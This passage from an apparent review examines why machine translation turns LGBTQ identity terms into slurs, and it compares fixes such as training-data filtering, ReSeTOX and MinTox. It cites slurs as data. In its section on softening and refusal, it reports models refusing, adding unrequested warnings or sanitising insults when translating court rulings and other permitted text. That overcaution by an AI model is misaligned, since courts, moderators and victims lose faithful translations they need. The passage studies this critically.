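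Missing information is most plausible in languages with little training text. The poor transfer to Amharic and the 48% error rate for "queer" in Kinyarwanda fit this explanation. It is less convincing for French and Spanish, where a model has far more text to learn from that a word is insulting. A model might also encode the difference wrongly, for instance if a slur appeared in its training text mainly in writing by people who had reclaimed it.

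In the context of safety training, *Qwen-Scope* describes models that have features for harmful concepts but do not reliably act on them. Translation training could similarly leave models with information they do not use, because it rewards matching the human translation and does not penalise a slur more than any other wrong word.

When the Qwen team strengthened a feature for classical Chinese, the model continued a modern story in a classical style without changing the story's direction. This demonstration shows that a style feature can affect what a model writes, but not how much such features influence an ordinary translation, when nobody is strengthening them.

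If hostile usage in the training data explains the errors, the model has encoded a social meaning, but the wrong one for the sentence. It could have learned this meaning from bullies' lines in film subtitles, for example. People who use the word as an insult rarely say "I love being a queer parent", so a model that had learned the usage in detail would choose a different word there. Hostile usage therefore explains the error only if the model also fails to use the context. In Eckert's terms, the model would have reduced a word with many potential meanings to its most common one.

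Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, collected 4,983 social media posts for a competition to detect reclaimed slurs. The posts contained words from a list of slurs and related terms. To find more reclaimed uses, the researchers favoured posts that also contained words such as "pride" or "rainbow". Even so, most annotators saw reclamation in only 19% of the Italian posts, 15% of the Spanish and 9% of the English. The other posts were not all hostile. In one Spanish post, the writer complained that people in a Pride parade had shouted "marica" at him.

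The annotators, all native speakers, often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In one English post, the writer says they use "tranny", a slur for trans people, only when working on their cars, where it is short for "transmission". The final label was "reclaimed", although the writer says they don't use the word for people.

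The organisers gave the annotators no biographies of the English authors, which may have made the task harder. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, based their entry on the idea that the author's identity matters. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) adds that ways of reclaiming slurs vary by language and culture. Many short posts may therefore have no single social meaning that a model should have encoded.

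### Attitudes to identity terms across languages

If hostile usage causes the errors, a model's associations with a group should vary between languages and be most negative for the terms that most often become slurs. There is good evidence that they vary. In *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages* (2023), Levy, John and colleagues trained multilingual models to classify sentences as positive or negative, then tested them on human translations of the same sentences in five languages. One model classified "As a Black woman, she feels hopeless" as positive in English and negative in Chinese. When the sentence said "an Asian woman" instead, the model classified it as negative in English and positive in Chinese.

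In tests by Levy and colleagues, the models tended to favour groups that were dominant in each language's culture, such as the majority religion. This suggests that a multilingual model does not apply one set of attitudes to every language. Training the classifier on several languages together generally increased the differences between groups. The tests covered race, religion, nationality and binary gender, but not sexual orientation.

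Versions of WinoQueer fill part of that gap. Each sentence pair applies the same stereotype to a queer group and to a counterpart, as in "gay men are weak" and "straight men are weak". The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns the shared words ("are weak") a higher probability after the queer group. A score of 50% means the model has no overall tendency either way.

Morch and Braun tested eight models on their German translation of the set and on 387 new pairs based on a survey of 103 queer German speakers. In *WinoQueer-NL*, Beuk and Spanakis (2026) tested 13 models in Dutch after asking 43 queer Dutch speakers which stereotypes they recognised. Both papers also quote the earlier English and Norwegian results.

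| Test set | Sentence pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| English, original | 45,540 | 66.5% |
| Norwegian | 283 | 68.3% |
| German, translated | 45,540 | 49.3% |
| German, from the survey | 387 | 56.3% |
| Dutch | 42,906 | 50.5% |

The studies in the table used different models, names and stereotypes, so the table does not show that German and Dutch models are fairer than English ones. An average near 50% can also hide strong preferences in opposite directions. The Dutch average was 79% for non-binary people, 74% for transgender people and 37% for gay people. One small Llama model scored 96% for non-binary people and 6% for gay people.

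The choice of stereotypes made a large difference in German. A BERT language model trained only on German scored 56.4% on the translated set and 83.0% on the survey set, while multilingual BERT scored 58.4% and 56.3%. Morch and Braun suggest that the German model had absorbed local stereotypes more strongly, as one would expect if models learn the attitudes in their training text.

Morch and Braun's averages do not support their further claim that bias against transgender people was consistently the highest. Non-binary people had the highest score on the translated set, at 68.7%, and queer people had the highest on the survey set, at 66.6%. The score for non-binary people fell to 35.7% on the survey set, so even the ranking of groups depends on which sentences are tested.

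These scores do not closely match the pattern of toxic translations. In the 2022 test, terms for sexual orientation were translated into toxic words about twice as often as terms for gender and sex, and "gay", "lesbian" and "queer" were among the worst. But the highest average scores in Dutch and in the translated German set are for non-binary and transgender people. The models and languages differ, so the mismatch is only weak evidence against the hostile-usage explanation.

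Word frequency may also be a simpler cause of the high scores for those two groups. WinoQueer pairs sentences about transgender and non-binary people with sentences about "cis" people, and sentences about gay or bisexual people with ones about "straight" or "heterosexual" people. "Cis" is a rarer word, and an unusual word can make the rest of a sentence less probable regardless of its meaning. Beuk and Spanakis accept that their method cannot fully remove the effects of word frequency.

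A more basic limitation is that WinoQueer measures what a model associates with a group, not whether it distinguishes a slur from a neutral name for that group. A model could prefer insulting sentences about lesbians and still encode "lesbian" as the polite word. The Dutch scores don't measure offensiveness either, since the models' preferences barely correlated (at most 0.12) with people's ratings of how offensive each stereotype was.

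### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish the three explanations by giving one model two tasks. The model would first rate the offensiveness of an English sentence, such as "I am a queer parent", and of two translations that are identical except that one uses a slur and the other a neutral word. It would then translate the English sentence in a separate session, so that its ratings could not affect the translation.

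The useful cases are those in which the model chooses the slur. Each explanation predicts a different set of ratings for them.

| Explanation | English sentence | Translation with the slur | Translation with the neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Unused information | Harmless | Offensive | Harmless |
| Hostile usage | Offensive | Offensive | Harmless |

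Suppose a model translates "queer" in an English sentence as a slur, although the target language has a neutral word. If the model rates the English sentence 1.3 for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5, the slur 4.6 and the neutral word 1.2, it has encoded the difference but failed to use it when translating. If it rates the English sentence 4.4, it has treated "queer" as an insult and translated it accordingly. Native speakers, including members of the group, should rate the same sentences, and the clearest test cases would be those on which they largely agree.

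With a model whose weights are published, the researchers could record probabilities as well as the final translation. They should add up the probabilities of all the neutral words, since a slur can be the most likely single word even when the neutral words are more likely combined. They should also vary the context. If a model produces the slur equally often in a friendly self-description and in a quoted threat, the context isn't affecting its translation, whatever its ratings.

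A model may rate "marica" as offensive because it learned this from dictionaries, without storing that information in a form that affects translation. Researchers could check this by looking for a feature that fires for the slur but not for its neutral counterpart in otherwise identical sentences, which would keep the subject constant, unlike the selection in *Qwen-Scope*. They could then remove the feature while the model translates. If slurs become more common, the model had been using the feature to avoid them. If nothing changes, the feature probably played little part, although the model might store the same information elsewhere.

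A dedicated translation system such as NLLB-200 cannot answer questions about offensiveness, so the ratings would have to come from a probe trained on its internal activations. The probe would need to be trained on pairs of sentences that are identical except that one uses the slur and the other the neutral word. Without this test on NLLB-200, results from a general model would not establish why "queer" was so often translated as an insult in 2022.

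## Preventing toxic translations, and what prevention can erase

Developers can try to stop a system from producing slurs before they know exactly why it does so. Google corrected its 2015 results only after a public complaint, but developers can act earlier by removing bad examples from the training text, changing how the program searches for a translation, or telling the model which words to use. All these remedies may cause the program to leave out the identity the speaker named, or tone down abuse the reader needs to see.

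Take the sentence "I love being a queer parent", and a system that translates "queer" into Spanish as the slur "marica".

### Filtering the training text

Costa-jussà and colleagues filtered training pairs by counting the words on each side that were on the toxicity word lists. Their strict filter drops a pair whenever the two counts differ, whether the translation has more listed words than the source or fewer. A milder filter drops a pair only when the counts differ by more than 1, the threshold Meta used for NLLB-200. The harshest filter drops every pair with a listed word on either side.

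In the earlier subtitle example, a film bully's "queer" becomes "marica" in Spanish. The Spanish list contains "marica", but the English list lacks "queer", so *s* is 0 and *t* is 1. The milder filter keeps the pair, but the strict filter drops it, removing one example that could lead the system to put a slur in the sentence about the parent. Both filters keep pairs with one listed slur on each side, so the system can still learn to translate abuse faithfully. The harshest filter removes such pairs too.

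The researchers trained a separate system for each language and filter, then used ETOX, the word-list program, to count toxic translations.

| Language | No filter | Milder | Strict | Harshest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1,167 | 1,373 | 129 | 14 |
| Catalan | 1,910 | 1,483 | 360 | 0 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 101 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 17 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 7,168 | 6,071 | 966 | 1,182 |
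| Kinyarwanda | 3,697 | 3,029 | 70 | 55 |
| Spanish | 2,320 | 1,171 | 247 | 0 |
| Western Persian | 700 | 844 | 80 | 53 |

Among the high-toxicity languages, the strict filter cut the count by the largest percentage in Kinyarwanda (98%). Quality scores barely changed outside French.

With the milder filter, toxicity rose in Basque, Western Persian and Traditional Chinese. The paper gives one result for each system, so these rises may only reflect differences between training runs.

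The French drop from 7,168 is hard to interpret because the unfiltered system's low quality suggests that something else went wrong in its training. Comparing the systems with the milder and strict filters is fairer, since they translated about equally well. Toxic translations fell 84%, from 6,071 with the milder filter to 966 with the strict one.

The filter and the test rely on the same word lists, so both miss any slur not on them. The real improvement may therefore be smaller than the table shows.

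Filtering can also remove the language of the people it is meant to protect. Dan and colleagues warn that filters for multilingual text can misclassify reclaimed slurs and dialect, and they cite work arguing that such filtering leaves vulnerable groups even less represented. Suppose a lesbian calls herself a "dyke", and a good translator uses a reclaimed word in the other language. If "dyke" is on the English list but the translation is not on the other language's list, the strict filter discards the pair, and the system loses an example of a good translation.

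### Adjusting attention when toxicity appears

Retraining a large system is slow and expensive. Two methods presented in 2023 avoid it by working during translation. One, *ReSeTOX*, changes the decoder's attention, the mechanism that gives some earlier words more weight than others. For each earlier word, the decoder stores a key, which determines how much weight the word gets, and a value, which holds the information the word passes on.

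1. A toxicity detector checks the unfinished translation at each step.
2. If it finds toxicity, the program calculates a loss, a number that is high when the likely next words are toxic or when their probabilities have moved far from the original ones.
3. The program adjusts the stored keys and values once, in the direction that lowers the loss. The model's permanent weights stay the same.
4. It recalculates the probabilities and ranks the candidate translations again.

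Let *p*ₖ be the original probability of word *k*, *q*ₖ its new probability, and *T*ₖ the detector's toxicity score, from 0 to 1. The loss has two parts:

*L*(toxicity) = −Σₖ *q*ₖ log θₖ, where θₖ = e^(1 − *T*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(1 − *T*ⱼ)

*L*(faithfulness) = Σₖ *q*ₖ log(*q*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

The researchers gave faithfulness a weight of 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for toxicity.

Suppose that, for the sentence about the parent, the system gives "marica" a probability of 0.40, "raro" ("strange") 0.25, the borrowed "queer" 0.20 and "gay" 0.15 (these figures are invented). A word list gives "marica" a toxicity score of 1 and the others 0, so θ is about 0.11 for "marica" and 0.30 for each of the others. The toxicity part rates "raro" the same as "queer" and "gay", because none of the three is on the list. The faithfulness part ranks "raro" above both, because the system gave it a higher probability.

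Minimizing this loss would raise the probabilities of the other words relative to "marica" by a factor of e^(0.2/0.8), or about 1.28. "Marica" would fall to 34% and "raro" would rise to 27%, so the slur would still be the most likely word. The program makes a single adjustment instead of finding the minimum, so the actual change could be larger or smaller.

In tests on a smaller version of NLLB-200, ReSeTOX reduced added toxicity by an average of 57% across 164 languages. The paper also reports that the system kept 99.5% of its translation quality, but this was measured on formal sentences with almost no added toxicity to correct. On HolisticBias, where the method did have toxic translations to change, measured similarity to the source stayed at about 95% of its original level in six languages.

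The method worked better on hallucinations than on mistranslations, which is a drawback for identity terms because the usual error with them is a mistranslation. The researchers add that the correct translation is usually not among the candidates, so reranking them cannot select it.

Three Spanish speakers compared 200 translations and generally preferred those produced with ReSeTOX. They were instructed to prefer a translation that omits a phrase to one that mistranslates it. By that rule, "I love being a parent" would count as an improvement on the slur, even though it omits the speaker's identity.

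### Translating again with the word barred

The other 2023 method, MinTox, is simpler. Costa-jussà and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Translate the sentence normally.
2. Check the translation against the word list. If nothing is on the list, keep it.
3. If the translation contains a listed word, check the source. If the source also contains one, keep the translation.
4. Otherwise, bar the offending word and translate again.

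Step 3 protects faithful translations of abuse, as long as the list for the source language includes the insult. Because of the same step, MinTox does nothing when a translation adds a slur to a source that contains one swear word.

MinTox removed between 25% and 95% of added toxicity, depending on the material and on whether the output was text or speech. It worked much better on text, because a system that produces speech can add errors after MinTox has checked the words. In a comparison on text translations of HolisticBias, ReSeTOX reduced the share of translations containing toxic words from 0.41% to 0.23%, and MinTox reduced it to 0.03%.

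With the invented probabilities above, MinTox bars "marica" and the program picks "raro". The translation now describes the speaker as a strange parent, and none of its words are on the word list. The paper's own examples show how varied the replacements can be. The first four below are translated back into English from Catalan, and the last from Russian.

| English source | First translation | After barring the word |
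|---|---|---|
| a plump father | a stupid father | a sturdy father |
| swole women are the worst | crazy women are the worst | women are the worst |
| a hearing-impaired girl | a shitty girl | a girl "of the herring" |
| a hunky grandma | an idiot grandma | a "burra" grandma ("donkey", an insult missing from the list) |
| I'm not a mute girl | I'm not a dumb girl | I'm not a deaf girl |

"Swole" means very muscular. The paper lists deletion among the outcomes that may preserve or improve quality, but here deleting the adjective turned an insult to muscular women into an insult to all women. The Russian replacement is polite but refers to the wrong disability.

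Barring one slur may also let in another. Before MinTox was applied, the toxic words in a set of Spanish translations included "maricón" and "mariquita", both insults for gay men. Afterwards, the remaining ones included "maricón" and "marica". This only hints at a substitution, because the paper leaves out some word forms and does not match these words to their sources. In Catalan, the barred word "porqueria" ("filth" or "rubbish") came back because MinTox had barred one way of splitting it into pieces and the translation system produced it another way.

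A faulty list can damage a correct translation. In one *ReSeTOX* example, an English sentence explained that "Homo erectus" means "upright man". The French translation was accurate, but the correction removed the explanation, presumably because "homo" is also an insult and so was on the list. A list can also bar a word that a community uses for itself. A Spanish speaker who proudly calls himself "marica" might choose that word to translate "queer" in his own writing, but MinTox would bar it because "queer" is not on the English list.

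### Instructions, glossaries and term lists

General language models accept written instructions, so a user can explain what a translation is for. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, cite studies in which instructions about terminology, audience, tone or grammatical gender changed a model's translations without retraining. They also examined the rules that human translators had followed for four collections of social media posts. All four sets of rules required translators to carry over open profanity. When the writer had partly hidden a word, as in "f*ck", three sets required translators to restore the full word and one required them to keep it partly hidden.

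Nishimwe and colleagues gave the same rules to three language models. Scores depended heavily on the instructions and improved when the instructions matched the rules behind the human translations. A model that censors a swear word may therefore understand the sentence but be following a different rule.

For the sentence about the parent, a user could write: "Translate 'queer' as a self-description, not an insult. Keep any insult that the writer quotes." Nobody seems to have measured how well such an instruction works for identity terms. Wiśniewski and Czudy found that asking small models to preserve emotion and tone made little difference on average, so a general request may not be enough.

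A glossary is more specific. An entry that translates "queer" into Spanish as the borrowed "queer" would fix this sentence, but a program that applied it everywhere would also use the borrowed word for a strange noise and remove the insult from a bully's threat. Morch and Braun used scripts to help correct their German translations, which works well when thousands of sentences use "queer" in only one sense. Even expert entries do not always help. With the glossary that Adamidou and Wang tested, more Dutch terms matched the experts' choices, but fewer Swedish ones did.

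A term list with definitions and usage notes can record more than a one-word equivalent. Veloso and colleagues built their list of queer slang from existing catalogues and filled some gaps from university glossaries. They could not find a rigorous definition of "femme dyke", so they described its meaning as unclear, which is more useful to a translator than a confident but wrong equivalent. However, their list is in English, and reviewers of English slang cannot say which Spanish word a queer parent in Madrid or Bogotá would accept.

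### When a model softens or refuses an insult

Moderators and courts need faithful translations of insults, as with the abusive message and the guard's slur described earlier. Inconsistent translations can also make a victim giving evidence appear to have changed her story, for example if one version of her statement says "faggot" and another says "homosexual".

Models trained to avoid offensive language can give moderators and courts inaccurate translations. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (Ge, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to keep Chinese, Malay and Tamil translations of Singlish as harmful as the originals. Singlish, the everyday speech of Singapore, mixes English with Malay, Hokkien and other languages. Over three rounds, volunteers chose or wrote translations for 20 sentences, half of them harmful. For each new sentence,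 the researchers then showed the model the most similar of these examples.

Other annotators rated 200 of the resulting translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and tone. Malay averaged 4.09 and Chinese 3.83, close to the scores for the human-approved examples. Tamil averaged only 2.49. Annotators found many Tamil translations "overly sanitized", with softer insults and polite forms in place of slang. The model is probably not the only cause of the low Tamil score, since the approved Tamil examples scored only 3.30 and just two people rated the Tamil.

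An automatic check would have missed the problem. When the researchers had the 20 example sentences translated into each of the three languages and then back into Singlish, the sentences that came back from Tamil were the most similar to the originals.

Some models block certain sentences instead of translating them. *MultiSlav* (2025) tested two older models on a standard set of sentences and found that GPT-3.5 returned nothing in 0.55% of cases and PaLM-2 in 0.12%. One model translated a sentence about an exploding apartment into Polish but blocked the same sentence in Czech.

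Refusals are more common with disturbing text. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models to draft translations. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 100 severe passages from the court's criminal rulings.

| Model | Refused to translate | Added a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 7.0% | 0.0% |
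| Llama 3.3 | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Apertus | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Wuhrmann and colleagues object to the warnings as well as the refusals, because court staff may see a warning as an attempt to influence how they judge a case. Llama's refusal rate also varied with the target language, from 13.6% for French to 1.9% for German. Most of the passages described sexual offences or the abuse of minors, so the rates do not show how often the models would refuse to translate a witness's account of a homophobic insult.

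Whether a model refuses can also depend on the target of the abuse. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hate speech politely. The models refused more often when the text was more toxic, and when it attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. The task was not translation, but a similar bias in translation would leave some victims with less usable evidence than others.

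*Translate, then Detect* reported that further training a Llama model on translation reduced refusals in every language tested. People also checked a sample of the original model's apparent refusals. All of them were real in German and Thai, but only 40% were in Levantine Arabic, so automatic counts can overstate how often a model refuses. The retrained model translated every sentence in the sample.

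### Detecting hate speech through translation

Moderation systems often translate posts into English before checking them for toxicity, because English has the best toxicity detectors. *Translate, then Detect* found that this worked better than classifying the original post in 13 of 16 languages when the available classifiers were trained on a different kind of text from the test data. When a classifier was trained on the same kind of text, translation worked better in only three of seven languages. Translation also helped more in languages with plenty of text online, so it could widen the gap between well-supported and poorly supported languages.

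Results for abuse of LGBTQ people are less encouraging. *Is Hate Lost in Translation?* used GPT-3.5 to check posts for such abuse, translate them into English, and check the translations.

| Language of the posts | Hateful posts found in the original | Found after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 89% | 68% |
| Chinese | 74% | 66% |
| Mixed English and Tamil | 50% | 29% |

The two studies' findings are compatible. *Translate, then Detect* compared different classifiers on general toxicity and chose the best combination for each language. The GPT-3.5 study used one model throughout, so its results better isolate what translation loses. Its posts also depended heavily on slang about gay and trans people.

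Misunderstood slang explains some of the loss. An Italian post called someone named Sala a "ricchione", a southern Italian slur for gay men, and the model translated it as "rich man". In another post, it translated the number 9, which Tamil speakers use to refer to trans people, as a score of "9 out of 10". Because the model mistranslated these terms rather than softening them, an instruction to preserve insults would probably not have helped, but a term list that included regional slang might have.

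GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may know these words. After extra training on labelled posts, GPT-3.5 still did better on the originals than on translations in all three languages. Moderators who can have posts classified in their original language should therefore do so, and use translations mainly for reading them.

### Who decides which word is acceptable

Every word list, glossary and instruction reflects someone's judgement about which words are acceptable, by default that of a developer or a translator the developer has hired. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Reiter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 79,286 social media posts about machine translation and found that priorities differed among AI developers, professional translators, language learners and companies that sell language services. Developers mostly discussed quality as a matter of model performance, while translators cared about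 nuance. Translators were the most critical, including on bias and ethics, and the companies were the most positive.

A language model sorted the posts into groups and was right about 82% of the time, so some of the differences between the groups may be inaccurate. The study also had no separate group for the people described in translations, although a slur would harm them most.

Dan and colleagues want those people to have more say and call for community-led annotation. The Singlish study supports them, because people who dislike crude language can soften a translation just as a model can. Ge and colleagues found that their first volunteers, who worked for public-sector organisations, applied stricter moral standards when writing their own translations. The team therefore recruited university students, who were more comfortable with slang, to rate the final results.

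People within a community differ over which words are acceptable, however. Some older gay men still reject "queer", and annotators often disagree about whether a post reclaims a slur. A terminology centre or a guide for interpreters can give a clearer answer, but that answer can go out of date. The preferred Arabic words for trans people, for example, changed within a few years. For Nishimwe and colleagues, the right translation depends instead on its purpose. This works well for choosing different wording for a film subtitle and a formal report, but it could also let a company remove "queer" because its advertisers dislike the word.

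These views conflict less if the choice of term depends on whose words are being translated. A woman describing herself should choose her own label, and the Canadian refugee board already lets claimants do so. When she quotes an attacker, the translator should preserve the insult, even if her community prefers another term. When a stranger mentions her neutrally, the best available substitute for asking her is guidance from people who share her identity and speak the target language.

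A translation program can rarely determine which of these situations applies, but it can show the user the options. Google Translate partly does this by offering alternative phrasings with notes on tone. When translating "I love being a queer parent" into Spanish, a program could offer "gay", "marica" and the borrowed word "queer", and explain in English that "marica" is a slur some gay men use for themselves. The parent could then choose without knowing Spanish.
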